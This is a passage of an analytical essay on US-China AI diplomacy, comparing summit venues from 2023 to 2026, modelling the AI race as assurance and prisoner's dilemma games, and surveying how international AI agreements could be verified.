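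Switzerland and Austria can still claim more distance from Washington than the others. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close partners buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Belgium, Britain, France and the Netherlands were on the list, but Switzerland and Austria were not. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect. Being left off such a list is inconvenient for a country's laboratories, but it helps the country host Chinese delegations.

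Rivals seem to accept hosts that are not neutral. Chinese trade negotiators met the Americans in London, Stockholm and Madrid in 2025, all capitals of NATO members. AsiaOne's *Disputes with China won't be to blame if Trump delays summit* (2026) reports that they met in March 2026 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, which includes the United States but not China. Both sides need only trust the host not to interfere. European cities can still meet that standard, but they lose much of their distinct advantage because Singapore or Kuala Lumpur can meet it too.

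### AI meetings by place and rank

The table covers 15 AI meetings, with the steps they or the processes behind them have reached on the outcome scale.

| Date | Place | Parties | Highest rank | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The Hague | About 60 governments | Ministers | 3 |
| July and October 2023 | Geneva | Western AI companies, Chinese experts | No officials | 1 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | 28 countries, the EU, companies | Leaders | 3 |
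| April 2024 | Vienna | More than 140 states | Ministers | 1 |
| May 2024 | Geneva | United States, China | Senior officials | 2 |
| May 2024 | Seoul | 27 countries, the EU, companies | Leaders | 3 |
| November 2024 | Lima | United States, China | Presidents | 2 |
| February 2025 | Paris | About 60 countries and bodies | Leaders | 3 |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | About 118 countries, companies | Leaders | 3 |
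| May 2026 | Beijing | United States, China | Presidents | 2 |
| July 2026 | Geneva | 163 countries | Ministers | 4 |
| September 2026 | New York | United States, China | Ministers | 2 |
| September 2026 | Washington | United States, China | Presidents | 4 for the dialogue, 2 for the incident channel |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | United States, China | Presidents | 2 |
| November 2026 | Geneva | Members of the conventional weapons treaty | Diplomats | 4 |

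On a quick reading, the US-China rows count against Europe as a host. The one official meeting held there produced only separate readouts. The dialogue and the incident channel came out of meetings in Washington, and the understandings on nuclear weapons and military AI came out of those in Lima and Shenzhen.

But the delegates' rank changed along with the place. The officials who met in Geneva, unlike presidents, had no authority to promise anything important. If Biden and Xi had met in Geneva in 2024 and their officials in Lima, the understanding on nuclear weapons might have been reached in Geneva. The table contains no US-China meeting of presidents in Europe and no meeting of lower officials in either capital, so it can't separate the effect of the city from the effect of rank.

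Leaders and officials also choose places for different reasons. Lima and Shenzhen were hosting the annual APEC summit, which both presidents had reason to attend anyway and which has no EU members. Lima was also in a third country, so it is evidence against the need for a European city but not against the need for a neutral one. Officials have more freedom and can pick a quiet place when relations are tense. The hardest talks then take place on neutral ground, which makes neutral venues look unproductive.

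Other factors also changed between 2024 and 2026. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that Trump feels free to approve the talks because he is confident that the United States leads in AI. Meeting in Washington would not have given Biden the same freedom.

Even the ratings can mislead about the role a place played. The UN Dialogue met in Geneva and is at step 4, but that rating comes from a resolution adopted in New York. The Shenzhen meeting got much attention, yet WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found that the trip led mostly to agreements to keep talking.

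### The same negotiators in different cities

The US-China trade talks allow a better comparison because the main negotiators stayed almost the same while the cities changed. Scott Bessent, Jamieson Greer and He Lifeng met in Geneva in May 2025, London in June, Stockholm in July, Madrid in September, Kuala Lumpur in October and Paris in March 2026. They met in New York in September 2026, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) calls the New York talks the eighth round, so there was probably another between Paris and New York.

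The Geneva talks produced the most dramatic result. The two governments had raised tariffs above 100 per cent on most of each other's goods, and after a weekend of negotiation each cut them by 115 percentage points for 90 days. Neither could easily have sent a minister to the other's capital that week without appearing to give in. Europe was also convenient for He Lifeng, who went on to France for economic talks. But the tariffs were hurting both economies, which gave the negotiators a strong reason to agree wherever they met.

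The New York round, which added AI, was also productive, so neutral ground was not necessary by then. It probably mattered more in May 2025, when relations were at their worst, than in September 2026, when Xi was about to visit Washington. Other officials had also stopped avoiding each other's countries. In November 2026 the two armed forces held talks in Washington and Shanghai, though in September a Chinese general and the American admiral responsible for the Pacific had met in Canada, according to The Korea Times.

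The Paris round helped prepare a decision that leaders took in Beijing, much as the delegations in Helsinki and Vienna had prepared the treaty signed in Moscow. In Paris, Greer described a possible US-China Board of Trade as part of a work plan for the presidents. In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to create it. The board began operating in late September, and its agriculture group met in Beijing in November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade in Beijing* (2026).

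The AI talks of 2026 skipped that stage and went straight from the Beijing summit to New York and Washington. This was quick, but the leaders announced an incident channel before anyone had settled what an incident was. A few weeks of technical work in Geneva or Vienna could help define it, as could the same work in Singapore, or in Beijing if relations stay good. If the trade truce lapses in January 2027 and visits become awkward again, a European city will have more to offer than it did in 2026.

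### What guests pay and hosts gain

A European venue costs some delegations much more than others. A delegate from Fiji needs more than a day to reach Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, and a small government may have to choose between sending a technical expert and a diplomat. Permanent missions reduce this problem because they already have staff in the city, but the person assigned to AI may also be covering health, trade and refugees.

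Visas are a bigger obstacle for people outside government than for ministers, who rarely have trouble getting in. Geneva, Vienna, Paris, Brussels and The Hague are all in the Schengen area, which has common rules for short visits. In 2024 Schengen consulates refused about one in seven applications worldwide, but more than two in five from Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal. A Nigerian researcher invited to speak about how models perform in Yoruba may well have trouble getting a visa, and without such people the speakers at a meeting about worldwide access to AI are mainly officials.

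Moving meetings to the United States would not solve visa problems. In 1988 Washington refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. The next session of the UN's AI Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and some delegations from governments hostile to Washington may find New York harder to reach than Geneva.

Hosts gain publicity, and most use it to promote their own industry or rules. On the eve of the 2025 Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Rösti told a technology forum in Bern in September 2026 that the main goal of the Geneva summit was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI, according to Netzwoche's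 *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) ("Federal Councillor Albert Rösti and Digitalswitzerland get Switzerland fit for the AI summit").

Such aims are not always harmful, since a host that wants something may work harder for a result. Austria used its Vienna conference to push for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and everyone who attended knew its position. Investment is a more awkward aim for a safety summit, because the host hopes to attract the same companies whose models the other guests want to discuss. A Swiss minister who is asking those companies for data centres will find it harder to ask them to accept outside testing.

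## Whether talks build trust during a technology race

Supporters of AI talks often say that meetings build trust between rivals, whichever city hosts them. This claim is hard to test unless "trust" is defined. Here, a government's trust in a rival means the probability, p, that it assigns to the rival restraining itself. The value of p is 0 if the government is sure its rival will race and 1 if it is sure its rival will hold back.

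Trust is different from goodwill. Two presidents can enjoy each other's company while each expects the other's laboratories to press ahead. Washington could dislike Beijing and still trust it to avoid a dangerous experiment, because an accident would hurt China too. Trust is also different from verification, which reduces the need for trust by letting a government check its rival's conduct.

### Why racing developers take risks

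*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

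Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1. With enmity at 1, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if nobody knows how capable either team is, and 67 per cent if everybody knows. With enmity at 0.5, the chance falls to zero if nobody knows and to 42 per cent if everybody knows.

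Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations as one way to reduce enmity, which supports the case for dialogue. But the choice of topics matters, because a leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Delegates who compare how far their models have come could therefore increase the danger even while relations improve. Total secrecy is no solution, because it can get in the way of trust. Delegates can ease the problem by discussing safeguards instead of capabilities, though some safety tests also reveal capabilities.

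### A race between two governments

The teams in that model cannot agree to stop. A simpler game shows what an agreement would require. Two governments each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the government choosing the row.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
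| Race | 3 | 1 |

The technology race is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but prefers to race if the other races. Both would most prefer mutual restraint, but a government may still race if it fears the other will.

A government that restrains itself gets 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of 4p. If it races, it averages 3p + (1 − p). Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 3p + (1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2.

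At p = 0.4, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so the government races. If talks raise p to 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so it chooses restraint. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 would add as much trust but would not change the government's decision. Early rounds of a dialogue could therefore do some good without any visible effect on what governments do.

### Why a promise may prove nothing

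*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) sets out an objection that the game theorist Robert Aumann raised in 1990. In the example, a government that secretly means to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival restrains itself and only 1 if the rival races too. It therefore wants the rival to hold back, and will promise restraint if that helps. An honest government makes the same promise, so hearing it should not change p. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because making it does not directly change the speaker's payoff, whether it is true or false.

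Other economists have doubted that the objection settles the matter. Joseph Farrell accepted it for players who choose their action before their message, but found the result unclear when players speak before deciding. Governments often speak before deciding. An official may promise restraint while colleagues at home are still arguing about it, and the promise may strengthen one side.

A government can also show that it is trustworthy by doing something that a government intent on racing would be reluctant to copy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, calls such actions costly signals and finds that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Stopping a large training run for three months and letting foreign inspectors count the idle chips might qualify, because a government intent on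 winning would not want to lose the time. Hosting an expensive banquet would not qualify, because a government planning to race could afford it just as easily.

Suppose p, the probability that a government intends restraint, is 0.4, and that 80 per cent of governments that intend restraint would stop a training run, compared with 20 per cent of those that intend to race. Seeing the government stop the run should raise p to about 0.73. If both kinds of government were equally likely to stop it, p would stay at 0.4.

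Talk may sometimes have consequences that make it believable. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state can reassure others by keeping up a cooperative public line, since a hostile state would have to hide its real policy, and hiding it would put that state at a disadvantage. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* makes a related argument that a leader's stated intention becomes believable if investors make expensive changes because they expect two leaders to cooperate. For example, an announced pause in AI development would be more convincing if chip orders fell the next day.

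### What verification changes

Now suppose that each side has a chance d of catching the other racing in time to start racing too, in which case both get 1. A government that restrains itself then averages 4p + d(1 − p), because it sometimes gets 1 instead of nothing when the rival cheats. A government that races averages p(3 − 2d) + (1 − p), because it sometimes loses its advantage. Restraint does at least as well as racing when p is at least (1 − d)/(2 + d). If d is 0.5, the threshold for p falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

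Verification matters even more if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Promises are never enough, because a government that fully believed them would still get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. With verification, restraint becomes worthwhile once p reaches (1 − d)/(3d), which is 1/3 when d is 0.5.

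| Chance of timely detection (d) | Trust needed if racing alone pays 3 | Trust needed if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | No level is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

If the payoff from racing alone is 5 and detection (d) is below a quarter, even complete trust is not enough. Above a quarter, each improvement in detection makes up for a lot of missing trust. Talks that help two governments design an inspection may therefore achieve more than talks that persuade them to trust each other.

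### Which game the governments are in

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank the outcomes in the same order as the example's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so they consider cooperation achievable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, assuming that governments care more about their capability relative to a rival's than about absolute safety. Under that assumption, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure immediately, while the danger from a badly controlled system comes later.

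Whether talks help during a technology race depends partly on how likely officials think a disaster is. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a government, while racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. If the risk of disaster exceeds 20 per cent, racing alone is worth less than 4 on average, so mutual restraint is the better outcome. Scientific exchanges could therefore help by changing officials' estimates of the risk, even if neither government came to trust the other more.

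American officials have mostly described the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). An official who believes this will see holding back alone as a catastrophe and will want very reliable checks before agreeing to anything. President Trump has also made clear that he does not want to share the American lead, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

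American proposals for restraint look different from Beijing. In March 2023, five months after Washington introduced broad controls on advanced chips, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of containing and suppressing China. A Chinese official who sees chip controls that way has reason to distrust a safety agreement, both because the United States might break it and because a mutual pause would leave China in second place even if both sides kept it. Mutual restraint may therefore be worth less than 4 to China, and better American promises would not raise that value.

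*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Chinese companies give American officials some reason to doubt this. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. His plan is not government policy, but American planners may treat it as if it were.

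### Unequal rivals, companies and repeated rounds

The two governments in the example are equally strong. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard that choose between pausing and racing, and they assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They vary the gap between the two countries, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible at all. Depending on these, the countries end up in one of four situations:

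- Both pause, because each fears a catastrophe enough to do so whatever the other does.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, as in the assurance game.
- The leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Building trust changes the result only in the third case. If both countries fear defeat more than disaster, reassurance makes no difference, and if only the laggard wants to race, it hopes to exploit the leader's sincerity. Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure on both countries to race is strongest when they are nearly level, which may be close to the current position. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, says the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports.

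The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. However, the model produces a race under many settings, so it does not assume its conclusion.

A government's promise is only as reliable as its control over the companies developing AI. If a country has ten leading developers and each independently keeps to an agreement with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten do is about 0.6, just above the threshold of one half in the original example. If the probability for each is 0.9, the chance falls to about 0.35 and the rival should race. Inspectors and domestic laws would reduce this risk more than warmer relations between presidents.

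Cooperation is easier when governments deal with each other repeatedly, because a cheat can expect retaliation. Even if racing alone yields a payoff of 5, two governments can sustain restraint provided that each would respond to cheating by racing permanently and values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. This threat fails if one secret advance is decisive, because the loser may have no means of punishing the winner. Trade negotiators can punish a broken tariff promise the next month, but nobody knows whether a government that lost a race to superintelligence would have another chance to respond.

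### What experiments show about promises

Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's objection with 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. The volunteers played in pairs, each choosing between a cautious option and a risky one that paid best if both took it. They played ten rounds for money, with a new partner each time. In some sessions they first announced what they intended to do, but they were free to choose differently.

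In one version of the game, a cautious player earned the same whatever the partner did, and so had nothing to gain by misleading the partner. With announcements, pairs reached the best joint outcome 70 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent without them. Players who said they would take the risky option did so 87 per cent of the time.

In the other version, a cautious player earned more if the partner took the risk, just as a government that keeps racing gains when its rival holds back. Here, announcements raised the share of best outcomes only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent, and players kept their promise to take the risk just 45 per cent of the time. Talk also left more players exposed, raising the share of rounds in which only one took the risk from 27 to 47 per cent.

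Aumann was therefore largely right, though cheap talk did have some effect. If governments behaved like the Manchester volunteers and faced the payoffs in the earlier example, talking would raise their combined average from about 2.6 to 3.6. But it would also make one of them much more likely to end up with nothing, and a government may care more about avoiding that than about the average.

Actions can be more persuasive than words. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2002) compared messages with information about a partner's action in the previous round. Seeing past behaviour worked better when players had no good reason to believe messages. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory in the laboratory and reported strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted.

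Costly signals do not persuade everyone equally, however. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the signals drove opinions further apart. If the same holds for AI, a Chinese concession would mostly impress Americans who already favour talks, while those able to block an agreement would stay suspicious. Trained officials might read the evidence differently from the public, but they are also accountable to it.

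All these experiments differ greatly from diplomacy. Volunteers in Manchester could send only a one-word announcement to a stranger, with a few pounds at stake. Delegations can ask questions, notice evasions and meet again, but they also have far more to gain from a successful lie.

### Leaders who meet in person

Leaders often believe that they can judge a counterpart by meeting in person. Marcus Holmes, in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2013), argues that they are partly right, because people pick up intentions from expressions and gestures that are hard to fake. Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *The Personal Touch* (2012), find that leaders rely on such impressions, but this does not show that the impressions are accurate. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 wrongly convinced that Hitler would keep his word.

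Research on lying gives little support to leaders who trust their instincts to detect it. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The participants mostly judged strangers, so leaders who meet repeatedly may do better.

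Trust between leaders also lasts only as long as they stay in power. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem while both were in charge, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But the Democrats had won both houses of Congress two weeks earlier, and one analyst told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he promised. Xi could fully trust Trump's intentions and still doubt that the United States will keep an agreement.

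Some observers recommend starting with easier subjects. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that progress on farm trade could build "more mutual trust" before the two sides turned to AI and chips. A kept promise on soybeans shows that a government can deliver when doing so is easy and others can see the shipments at the port. It is much weaker evidence that the government would keep a promise about a secret training run, where cheating would bring a greater advantage and be harder to detect.

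### What arms control adds

Kydd applies his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and each admitted the other's inspectors. A year later, Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do that, so the cut gave the West better evidence of Soviet intentions than years of peaceful speeches had.

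Gorbachev also wanted to save money, so the cuts were less of a sacrifice than they seemed. But whatever his motive, they reduced his ability to launch the surprise attack the West feared. Talks also contributed. He and Ronald Reagan met in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, and their negotiators wrote the inspection rules. Nobody can separate the effect of the talks from that of the missile cuts.

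The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Other governments had accepted the Soviet promise with almost no means of detecting a violation, so in the example's terms, d was close to zero and racing alone looked attractive.

These cases favour talks that lead to visible action or inspection, but they do not show that such talks usually succeed. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also endanger a country's security. For example, inspectors who count missiles also learn where they are, which could help an adversary target them.

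### Ways to check an AI agreement

Inspectors would face the same problem in an AI data centre, whose owner wants to protect its models, data and code. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that a country has described its declared computing work accurately and that it has no undeclared work or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent methods, which cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

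Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add physical inspections. The table combines the two studies.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Number and location of chips | Could start at once, given access |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects, false declarations | Nearly ready |
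| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Simple, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | In use, but hard for others to check |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether a cluster does the work its owner declares | Needs research and new equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and secure sites for analysis |
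| Security features inside chips | Records of what a chip has done | Some exist, but a determined state could defeat them |

The technical methods in the last three rows could eventually be the most precise, but Baker and colleagues expect governments to be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret project would risk a long prison sentence, and an American might too, so even a method that is ready to use can work badly in both countries.

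Giving inspectors more access can sometimes make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, letting chips exchange data quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly with the outside. Such groups could still run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. This is politically difficult because a government has to let foreigners into its most valuable data centres.

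Training spread over many sites is a growing problem. Several centres with about 5,000 chips each might jointly train a model that none could train alone, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small facilities as well. Inspectors may also confirm that a developer followed a rule without knowing whether the rule makes anyone safer. For example, a limit on computing power doesn't prevent a dangerous model if a better method can produce the same model with less computing power.

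Nobody has a reliable estimate of d, the chance of timely detection, for any of these methods. If those available now gave even a one-in-four chance, the trust required in an assurance game would fall from a half to a third. The prisoner's dilemma would still require complete trust.

### How long a check stays useful

Detecting a violation helps only if the other side still has time to respond. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). He considers a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier model development from 2035 to 2040.

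In Gan's scenario, the trailing country, whether China or another, starts six months behind the leader, and computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. If the trailing country broke the agreement, it could use all the extra chips. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level, but after two years it would need less than six. The leader would therefore have less and less time to notice and react.

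Gan calculates that an agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs once this period falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19 of a planned 60-month pause. The agreement would last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, and about 25 months with joint commitments to safety research. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not hold even at the start.

These dates, including month 19, depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, so they are not a reliable basis for planning a treaty. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. If an agreement froze models but let both countries keep adding chips, detection would have to get faster every year. Negotiators would therefore have to limit chips too or keep improving inspections.

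Gan also finds that equal rivals are harder to reassure. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that the pressure to race is greatest when rivals are nearly equal.

### Objections to talking with a rival

Some American critics fear that talks give the side that is behind more time. Recent events partly support this concern. According to American press reports cited by CNA, Trump put off tougher chip limits around the time of the Shenzhen summit. He told reporters that it was unwise to "insult China just before you get there". The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing needs to stop a spiral of additional export controls and that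 Trump is Xi's best option.

Delaying a measure does harm if it would have worked. But the talks did not stop the chip rule of 16 November, and American laboratories kept working while the presidents met. Even a full American pause might do less harm than critics expect. In Gan's scenario, the follower gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it slows down when the leader stops, and a six-month lead takes a year to disappear. The four-fifths share follows from his assumptions and does not measure China's progress.

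Meetings can also lend respectability. James Chen, a professor at Tamkang University in Taipei, told CNA that Trump had raised Xi's international standing to "unprecedented heights", while Xi gave Trump a stage after the midterm losses. Respectability is less of a concern with China, which already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, than with an outlaw movement seeking recognition. A greater danger is that each leader values the ceremony enough to describe a weak understanding as a strong one, which could lead other officials to rely on it.

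The concern about leaks is better founded. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing a rival's progress can itself be dangerous. Governments can limit what they reveal by starting with procedures and published tests. But they cannot keep everything secret, because an agreement that reveals nothing about either side's conduct leaves d at zero.

Finally, a government can point to talks when critics ask why it has not regulated its own companies. Trump, for example, agreed to the new dialogue with China despite his reluctance to add guardrails. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees value in dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a modest step that reduces the fear of surprise.

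The race is a popular excuse for not regulating AI. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists turned Congress away from strict safety rules by arguing that the rules would hand America's advantage to China. Talks would make that argument easier to answer, because legislators could at least ask whether China would accept the same rule and how anyone would check, and the lobbyists would have to respond to a specific proposal. Legislators may still pass nothing, and a government that wants an excuse will probably find one with or without talks.
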